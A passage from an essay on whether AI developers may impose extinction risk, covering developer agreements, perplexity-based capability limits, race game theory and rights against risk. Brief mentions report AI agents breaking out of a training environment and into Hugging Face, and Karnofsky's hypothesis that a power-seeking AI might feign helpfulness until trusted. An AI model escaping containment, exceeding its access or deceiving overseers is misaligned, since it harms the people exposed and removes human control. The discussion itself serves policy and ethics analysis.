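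The 0.01% figure is invented, and no single number could describe the whole public. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 5% risk for a good chance of a cure. If most people's limit were 10%, the agreement would instead fail them by withholding benefits they thought worth the risk. In either case, the three companies could reach their agreement without finding out how much risk the public would accept.

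The deal's fairness also depends on what each party was entitled to do without it. Cedar received $110 billion for restraint because everyone assumed it was free to impose a 20% risk. If launching above the public's limit had required permission, Cedar could not have sold its restraint and would have had to offer the public something in return for permission.

### People who cannot bargain or pay

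Inviting the public to negotiate would still leave many people without a real say in the agreement, including the roughly two billion who are under 15. Parents make many decisions for their children, including some that involve danger, but they usually decide for one child at a time and with that child's interests in view. Letting parents sell a company the right to expose all children to a 5% risk of death would go far beyond that.

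Future people cannot pay AI developers to be cautious or sue them if they are not. Pigou described a similar problem with farm leases. Near the end of a lease, a tenant often took so much out of the soil that yields fell for years. Landlords could write penalties for this into the lease because they could refuse to sign without them. People who do not yet exist cannot demand such terms, and if humanity dies out, there will be nobody to compensate.

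Poor people alive today could in principle bargain, but bargaining measures what people want by what they can pay. For someone who lives on $3 a day, the $250 needed to buy out the developer is nearly three months' income, while a millionaire could pay it easily. Even if the two fear death equally, the millionaire's fear will have far more influence on the price. If the developer has to pay instead, people who badly need money may accept a small payment for a serious risk. They would have agreed in a sense, but the small payment would reflect their income more than how much they value their lives. Not all poor people would want a stricter limit, since many of them have more to gain than the rich from cheap medicine and faster growth. An agreement between developers ignores their wishes too.

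### Trades between people with different values

The bargain between Alder, Birch and Cedar used money, but people can also trade directly on their moral differences. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mainly about animal suffering. Paul eats meat and gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to Paul's cause. Paul does not think animals matter morally, but he agrees because the deal sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest price. Ord calls this a moral trade, an exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

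Even direct opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two donations would largely cancel out, and both think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000. The trade can still make sense if they disagree about some facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two political donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. They should still trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

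AI developers could make useful trades of this kind. A company devoted to people who are ill today might delay a launch by a year to do safety research if a company devoted to future generations paid for a year of medical treatment in poor countries. Each would get more of what it cares about, and outsiders would get both the treatment and the lower risk.

Other trades would harm outsiders. The company that cares about future generations might drop its opposition to a dangerous launch in return for a tenth of the profits, which it would spend on causes it thinks even more important. Both companies could sincerely believe they had improved the world, but everyone else would face a risk that the cautious company had been preventing.

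Ord begins by setting aside possible harm to people outside a trade, and such harm is easy to overlook in his basic diagram, which plots each option by how good it is according to each of two parties' values. Suppose the status quo scores 10 for both. An option that scores 12 for one and 13 for the other appears as the same gain for both parties whether it raises an outsider's score from 10 to 15 or cuts it to 2, because the diagram has no axis for the outsider. Ord notes that the method extends to any number of parties. Including everyone exposed to AI risk would take eight billion axes, and someone would have to fill in the scores of people who cannot speak for themselves.

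### Who should have a vote

A vote gives rich and poor people an equal say, but someone must still decide who may take part. To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues recommend a majority vote among those able to start the project, but they also raise an objection to it. Suppose two of the three agents able to start a project favour it, but it would affect millions of others, almost all of whom think it harmful. They write that it seems odd to prefer a vote among the three to a vote among everyone affected.

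They add that ability to start the project can be a biased test of who should get a vote, since some people lack the ability only because they thought the project a bad idea and never developed the means. Someone who could have founded an AI company but judged the technology too dangerous would have no vote on it, while those who founded one would.

There are also reasons to exclude some parties that could act. In one of the paper's examples, five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project that would affect the whole world. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth vote seems unfair because it would influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom. It could be unfair in the same way to let an AI company join talks to loosen a limit it did not intend to respect.

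Bostrom and colleagues mention one advantage of restricting the vote to those able to act: such people are relatively easy to identify. This is convenient for AI, since a handful of companies can agree in weeks, while a worldwide vote might never happen. But the ability to agree quickly gives the companies no authority over the people they leave out.

The paper gives another example of how much depends on who belongs to the group. Several mafia bosses run a cartel that any of them could destroy by withdrawing. A rule requiring them to respect each other's judgement would help them cooperate, which would leave society worse off. Coordination between AI companies could also benefit them at the public's expense, even though they are not criminal gangs. They can use a forum for agreeing on safety limits to agree on prices or on resistance to new laws.

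The other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues cleared to read the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good. Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among those colleagues, but a vote that included the American public, or opponents of the war elsewhere, might have favored publishing. An employee of an AI company who holds evidence of danger could face the same choice if colleagues oppose disclosure and the people exposed to the danger would want it.

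### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Developers have recently begun to discuss an agreement in earnest. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argues shared rules are necessary to keep careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI says that it halted work on its strongest models in September, when an agent broke out of a training environment, and that the halt had "a real competitive cost".

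As a measure of capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model reads text in small pieces and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

The expression inside the brackets is the model's loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had faced ten equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would promise not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

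Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks in detail.

Loss measures only pretraining, so it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the composite capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse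 without reducing the model's capability. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would make a limit harder to dodge, but where to set it would still depend on how much danger is acceptable and to whom. No known formula converts perplexity, or any of Kaplan's measures, into a probability of extinction, so a public that would accept a 0.01% risk could not tell whether a proposed threshold kept the risk that low.

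OpenAI's post goes further than the invented deal between Alder, Birch and Cedar by saying that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This concedes that developers lack the authority to settle the question alone. But as Constantin points out, the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone outside the companies judges whether the safeguards are adequate, but he has a point if each company judges its own, because the limit then moves whenever a developer is satisfied with its own work.

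### What outsiders can gain from an agreement they did not make

An agreement between developers can still be valuable. In the invented example, it cut the risk from 20% to 5%, which means 1.2 billion fewer expected deaths. Almost all of that benefit went to people who took no part in the agreement and gave up nothing for it. A public that would have chosen a risk of 0.01% still has good reason to prefer 5% to 20%, particularly if a law or treaty would come too late.

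Companies can move quickly when they want to. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that, on the day OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A company that delays alone must worry that rivals will use the time to overtake it (how far this worry excuses going ahead is a separate question about races). An agreement reduces that worry.

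In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examine a simple version of the proposal in which developers stop training models with lower perplexity for at least several months. They conclude that it would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. They share Kaplan's worry about cheating. In their extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but spotting subtler ones would require experts with access to the company's training methods and data.

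Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could keep discovering better training methods while they waited, without using them. This stored progress might leak to others or cause a sudden jump once the limit was lifted. Lorica (2026) reports a similar concern from Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues reply that such a jump would make the delay harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighed the time gained, and that the jump might never happen if developers relaxed the limit gradually. They would still prefer an agreement that also restricted the search for better methods.

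Larsen and colleagues' support depends partly on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and they note that Pachocki's post does not name one. An outside judge could stop companies from cheating each other, but would protect the public's preferred limit only if the agreement included it. Larsen and colleagues expect a first standard to make stricter ones easier to add, and think this probably outweighs the danger that it takes their place. They seem more likely to be right if legislators can still impose a lower limit, and less likely if developers offer their agreement as a substitute for legislation.

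## Whether competition excuses a developer

If any one AI company stopped, its rivals would carry on. Many people who fear superintelligence but help to build it justify their work this way. They argue that because someone will build it anyway, a careful developer adds little to the danger and may even reduce it. If they are right, they have the further justification that step 5 of the argument requires.

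In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic on the grounds that it could make overall risk lower than "if we didn't exist" by building carefully, publishing its safety methods and attracting talented people. He calls this a race to the top. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

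### The risk that one developer adds

Total risk is the chance that anybody's AI causes a catastrophe. A developer's marginal risk is the total risk with that developer in the race minus the total risk without it, so a developer that makes the world safer has a negative marginal risk. Marginal risk includes any danger the developer creates by speeding up its rivals, which is easy to forget because the disaster would come from a rival's system.

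Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on the defence in a comment on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If your company has, say, a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and things have about an 80% chance of going well when it moves quickly but only 60% when a rival does, stopping unilaterally is a bad bet.

| The careful company | Risk if a rival finishes first | Total risk |
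|---|---|---|
| stays out | 40% | 40% |
| competes, with no effect on rivals | 40% | 33% |
| competes and hurries its rivals | 50% | 40% |
| competes and hurries them more | 55% | 43% |

If the company has no effect on its rivals, it cuts the total risk by nearly 7 percentage points, but everyone still faces a one-in-three chance of disaster. Quitting would then make matters worse, but it does not follow that a 33% risk is acceptable. The benefit disappears if competition leads the rivals to cut corners and their own risk rises from 40% to 50%.

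Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best from the front and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which isn't worth it if even the best safety practice is inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can raise others' standards from second place. This is a good objection, because competing for the lead might raise the total risk even if competing from behind would lower it.

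### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

Competition can also push a developer into a launch that it expects to lose by. The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he revised in May 2026, models a race between two players, such as the US and China. Whoever deploys advanced AI first is the leader and pays a cost, I. With probability π (pi) the AI is aligned and produces value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

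leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player who expects the rival to deploy at any moment asks whether leading beats following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison however large it is. Holding back gives no protection against a disaster that hits everyone. Leading is better whenever V is above the preemption threshold:

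I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above a different level, the survival threshold:

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where each player rushes to deploy first even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, the follower gets nothing, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The preemption threshold is 100/0.8, or $125 billion. The survival threshold is (100 + 200)/0.8, or $375 billion. If the AI is worth $250 billion, the leader expects to lose $100 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each would rather lead than follow.

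If the catastrophe would instead cost each player $2 trillion, the survival threshold rises to $625 billion, which makes more launches unwise, but players are just as tempted to launch because the preemption threshold stays at $125 billion. The suicide region therefore doubles in width, from $250 billion to $500 billion.

### Whether rivals could hold back

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy. The follower's payoff already includes the rival's launch, so the players never compare launching with a world in which nobody launches. In the example, that world is worth zero to both, which is better than losing $100 billion or $200 billion. Tan defends the assumption by saying that he models a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

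*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts earlier, when two players can still choose whether to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. According to Tan's summary of the report, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it alone.

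The two models are more compatible than they seem. In the example above, a player who could trust the rival to wait would wait too, since launching alone loses $100 billion. The same is true throughout the suicide region, which is defined by the leader expecting a loss. A worse catastrophe therefore widens both the range in which frightened rivals rush and the range in which rivals who trust each other would hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race between states a trust dilemma for similar reasons and conclude that cooperation is achievable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

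Trust is harder to build when each player thinks it is the safer one. Tan extends his model to a player who believes its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out of the player's decision and becomes a reason to launch. Tan calls this extra incentive to lead the saviour premium, and it equals the cost of the catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. With Dearnaley's 80% and 60% and a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the premium is $200 billion. That is twice the cost of deployment, so the player would rather launch first even if the AI had no commercial value.

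This is the careful developer's defence in mathematical form, and it is valid if the player is right about both probabilities and about the rival's determination to launch. But Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their part in the race by claiming to be safer than the alternatives, as Tan notes, and they cannot all be right.

### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make the leader alone liable for a misaligned AI, so that part of the cost no longer cancels out. In the example, a liability of $1 trillion would raise the preemption threshold to $375 billion, the original survival threshold. Tan recommends a liability of twice the loss per player, $2 trillion here, because that would raise the preemption threshold to $625 billion, where a launch breaks even for the two players combined.

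Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan would have the leader deposit it before deployment. The leader would forfeit the deposit for launching without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. Tan's formula, however, charges the leader only if the AI turns out to be misaligned. If forfeiture were certain, losing $400 billion would deter as much as a 20% chance of paying $2 trillion. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and he expects liability to work best for disasters that people survive.

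The other proposal is to share the prize. If the follower received 40% of the AI's value in the example, both thresholds would be $625 billion and the suicide region would disappear. With an equal split, nobody would gain by going first. But the required share depends on D and π, which nobody can observe, and the winner would have to honour the agreement after gaining an enormous advantage.

Neither calculation accounts for harm to third parties, because Tan's "social" cost includes only the two players' losses. At the earlier price of $1 million a life, extinction would cost $8 quadrillion. A 20% risk of extinction would justify a launch only if the AI were worth about $2 quadrillion, which is 3,200 times the $625 billion threshold. If everyone's losses count, the AI's value would also have to include its benefits to everyone. Even if the players were the American and Chinese governments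 and counted every citizen's losses, they would leave out more than six billion people.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless it led to measures such as these. Recent events fit this only in part, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reacted to an incident in July 2026, although neither left the race. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

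### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He thought most people would be reluctant to take it very seriously in some cases, but that anyone who judges actions wholly by their consequences would find it very hard to challenge. He also distinguished it from similar excuses, such as the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

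Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) presents Glover's reply to the claim that small contributions to a harm don't matter, using the case of the Baked Bean Bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat a hundred beans each. If each bandit steals one plateful, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices any single theft, but the whole village still goes hungry. Under Glover's Principle of Divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction cannot dismiss its contribution as negligible, since it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

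The principle helps less when another bandit is waiting to take the same beans. Abstaining then saves nobody's lunch, so someone who cares only about consequences has no direct reason to abstain. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) offers one answer, that acting unfairly can be bad even when it makes no difference to anyone else. A company could be accused of this kind of unfairness if it urges everybody to slow down while keeping its own profits and its place in the race.

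A more serious problem is that every developer can make the same excuse. If five companies would each build superintelligence regardless of what the others did, each can truthfully say that quitting would not prevent superintelligence from being built. All five would then be excused, and nobody would have justified the risk they create together. The excuse may explain why one company should not quit alone, but it gives the public no reason to let all five continue.

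Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks this way of seeing the race is mistaken. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025, he accepted the moral reasoning for something like littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thinks alike refrained. But he thought many AI developers had no wish to slow down, because they did not believe in the risks or did not mind them. Such rivals would welcome Anthropic's departure. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the field, he expected progress to slow only slightly, and the result to be worse overall. (Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, since his wife is its president and one of its founders.)

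Carlsmith similarly argues that someone in a prisoner's dilemma might have reason to act the way they want all the players to act, but that this reason loses its force if some players will go ahead regardless.

More rivals now say they want to slow down than Karnofsky's account suggests. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development, and noted that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits. Signing a statement is easy, but these people at least claim to want a slowdown, which Karnofsky thought most players did not want.

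### When a developer should stop

Karnofsky has also described when he would pause if he ran an AI company, speaking only for himself. He would not use a fixed capability threshold. He would see no good reason to pause, however capable an AI was, if there were a strong enough case that it was not trying to take over. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and turn to safety research. If an AI might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody could be sure, he would ask what a pause would achieve. It might persuade governments to regulate and other companies to stop, or they might dismiss it and carry on.

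The uncertain case could easily be the usual one. Karnofsky told Wiblin that the best strategy for an AI seeking power might be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Such an AI would show no concrete signs of bad intent, so his clearest reason for a developer to stop might never apply to the most dangerous system. The decision to stop would then depend on a political guess about how others would react.

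If a developer's only reason to go ahead is that rivals would do so anyway, a rule that reliably stopped the rivals would remove that reason, so the developer should want the competition to end. Carlsmith, who does not think AI's benefits alone justify the risk at present, accepts this argument. He adds that even people who care only about the near term would probably do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years. He wants Anthropic to support the right kind of enforceable restraint, and he warns that competition is a bad excuse for people who simply want to be involved.

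Amodei supports slowing AI down, including by legislation, but calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Competition alone therefore cannot justify his choice to develop AI; the benefits must also be worth the risk.

The excuse also requires a developer to stop once its own presence does more harm than good. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is too weak, because safe AI might remain possible while Anthropic's participation pushed everyone to move too fast to achieve it, as in the last row of the table above. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He currently believes the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he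 would like. He adds that a fair comparison must consider what its staff would be doing if Anthropic did not exist.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing its models. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

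The AI Futures Project's model implies that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even one year is more than 100 times as long as the estimated gain.

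Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same group's model to this policy and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the reduced speed in his comparison from 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

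The estimate of two to three days gives some support to the claim that one company can do little alone, but it concerns a partial delay and does not show what would happen if Anthropic left the race. It also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and six weeks of work on security and alignment could make Anthropic's next model safer without changing that date much.

The delay also weakens any claim that competition leaves developers no choice. Anthropic waited six weeks though no incident forced it to, so it has some freedom to act on its own and cannot blame its rivals for every risk it takes.

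Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a developer that slows down is giving something up or already had a gap in its schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would just spend the six weeks on later stages of training. After earlier temporary slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic had said in June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could prove that they had slowed.

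Lifland thinks even a slowdown across the whole American industry would not be enough. His group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

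## Whether exposing someone to a risk violates a right

A developer could wrong the people it endangers even if it is right about its rivals. Coxon's accusation that two companies were "gambling with our lives" did not depend on the gamble going badly. If nothing goes wrong, the companies will have engaged in what philosophers call pure risk imposition, which is exposing someone to a chance of harm that does not occur.

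In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) starts from a case in which a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so nobody suffers injury or even fear. But the act has the usual marks of a rights infringement. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could punish the man severely.

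It is harder to say which right the man infringed. The sleeper has a right not to be harmed, but the man did no harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses an unsuspecting pedestrian, and separates whether the driver wronged the pedestrian from whether the risk was itself a harm. According to Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk can be a harm because exposure to it lowers a person's welfare. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, finds this plausible for passengers on a plane that takes off with defective engines. It is less plausible for the sleeper, whose life goes on exactly as it would have done. Alternatively, people may have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed, and the dispute is then about which risks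 that right covers.

### Every risk, or only high ones

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the Risk Thesis, which says that people have a right against others imposing any risk of harm on them. This explains the roulette case but seems to forbid far too much. Making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and cooking, driving and most other things people do also carry some risk to others. If nobody may ever infringe a right, a right against all risk makes ordinary life impossible. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

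McCarthy escapes it by denying that rights are absolute. If you will die without a drug, and a neighbour who is away on holiday has plenty, you may take some. You infringe the neighbour's property right and owe compensation, but you do nothing wrong. Some philosophers keep the word "violation" for an infringement that lacks sufficient justification. For risks, the burden on the person exposed is

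burden = severity of the harm × its probability

and the act is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs this burden. Toast needs almost no justification. A Sunday drive that gives a roadside resident a one-in-a-million chance of death needs only a little, and the driver's pleasure is enough. Speeding usually fails the test, though it may pass when someone in the car is critically injured. Exposing a person to intense radiation is so bad that, in normal circumstances, no benefit would justify doing it without consent.

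Smith objects that a right is worth very little if a desire for toast can outweigh it. McCarthy suspects that this discomfort is left over from the mistaken idea that rights are absolute, and adds that people probably take small risks to large numbers of strangers less seriously than they should.

Roulette is a harder case when the chance of death is very small. Suppose the man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fires at the sleeper. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, not much higher than on the Sunday drive, and he may enjoy the game as much as the driver enjoys the countryside. Yet only the drive is permissible. McCarthy suggests that this is because the player intends to impose a risk, while the driver merely foresees imposing one.

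Smith gives two good counterexamples. In the first, a man with a broken toaster plays the game because somebody has promised him a slice of toast if he does. He wants only the toast, but his act is hardly better than before. In the second, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster only to put his neighbour at some tiny risk. He acts maliciously, but the neighbour would not be justified in breaking his fingers to stop him.

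Under the High Risk Thesis, people have a right only against risks above a threshold, which Smith sets at 1 in 500,000 for the sake of argument. Making toast then infringes nobody's rights, so the thesis no longer rules out ordinary activities. But it has the unwelcome implication that playing Russian roulette on someone doesn't infringe their rights either if the risk is 1 in 600,000.

A threshold also rewards people for spreading danger around. Suppose a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each face a chance of one in a million. Provided these risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

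1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With the threshold at 1 in 500,000, the pond infringes the neighbour's right but the river infringes nobody's. The High Risk Thesis therefore favours the river, even though the river can be expected to harm a thousand times as many people. The Risk Thesis gives the more believable answer, because it implies a million infringements at the river and one at the pond. But it needs a way to add these infringements together, and McCarthy admits that nobody has a complete theory for doing this.

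### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

Robert Nozick raised many of these problems in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that a theory of natural rights could provide a threshold above which a risk infringes a right. One possible threshold is the smallest harm that would infringe a right if it were certain, so that a risk infringes a right when its expected harm is at least that great. This threshold would be close to zero, because even stealing a pin infringes the owner's right.

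Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act. Society could forbid it and punish people even when no harm results, allow it if anyone harmed is compensated, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk is compensated. Compensation suits many everyday risks, since finding every stranger at risk and bargaining with them in advance would cost more than the activity is worth.

He thought fear was a reason to forbid some acts even when the victims would receive full compensation. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that he will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid, even if you had once envied a neighbour who got $2,000 for an accidental break. Many people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them.

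Playing roulette on a sleeper is wrong even when nobody else knows about it, and fear does not explain why. Nozick noted that mining and railways may put passers-by at as much risk as roulette with enough chambers, and suggested that society allows them because they are valuable. Smith doubts that value or custom explains the difference. Making toast would not be as bad as shooting at sleepers even if few people owned toasters, and a town's cherished tradition of roulette would not make it acceptable. Nozick's approach works better for the chemical. He would allow pollution only if its benefits could cover full compensation for the people harmed, and the expected compensation for the river is a thousand times larger.

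Compensation cannot justify imposing a risk of extinction. McCarthy argues that a guarantee of full payment if harm occurs makes up for bearing the risk, whatever its probability. But nobody could honour that guarantee after an extinction, and no developer could afford to pay everyone in advance. Imposing the risk would therefore have to be prohibited, unless something other than compensation could justify it.

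Nozick also asked whether people who are forbidden to do something risky deserve compensation. He thought society should compensate a person with epilepsy if it forbids them to drive, because driving is a normal part of life and losing it is a serious disadvantage. But he thought neighbours owed nothing to a manufacturer if they stopped it from using an unusually dangerous process. An AI company is more like the manufacturer, since building superintelligence is not a normal part of anyone's life and the company has other ways to make money.

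The philosopher Sune Holm argues that neither of the usual solutions to the paralysis problem works as it stands. If every infringement creates a duty to compensate, as in McCarthy's theory, the paralysis returns. The High Risk Thesis avoids paralysis only if its threshold has a moral basis, and Holm has not found an adequate account of that basis. Without one, Holm thinks, the problem seems to rule out a right against risk.

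### Closed paths and normal outcomes

John Oberdiek tries to explain what is wrong with imposing a risk on someone. In his view, the risk sets back the person's autonomy by reducing the number of acceptable things they can do. His explanation does not treat the risk as a fraction of a harm. Steigleder illustrates it with Oberdiek's example of hidden traps. If someone lays traps all around you, you have fewer safe places to walk, even if you don't know about the traps and never step in one.

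This explains how a person can be wronged without noticing. On this view, dumping the chemical in the river is also worse than dumping it in the pond, because it makes the water unsafe for a million people instead of one. But even making toast removes a tiny part of a neighbour's safety. Stockholm University points out that if every loss of this kind counts equally, the paralysis returns, and that if the losses come in degrees, Oberdiek's theory will closely resemble McCarthy's. It would then have the same trouble distinguishing making toast from playing roulette at long odds.

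Steigleder adds that some risks take no safe options away from most of the people exposed. For example, a toxin might sicken only the 25% of people who have some unknown trait. Exposing the others still seems wrong when nobody can tell who has the trait.

In his own view, what matters is the danger a reasonable person would see at the time. Suppose a man finds a pistol on a table, doesn't know whether it is loaded, points it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so the companion was never really in danger, but the man still should not have done it.

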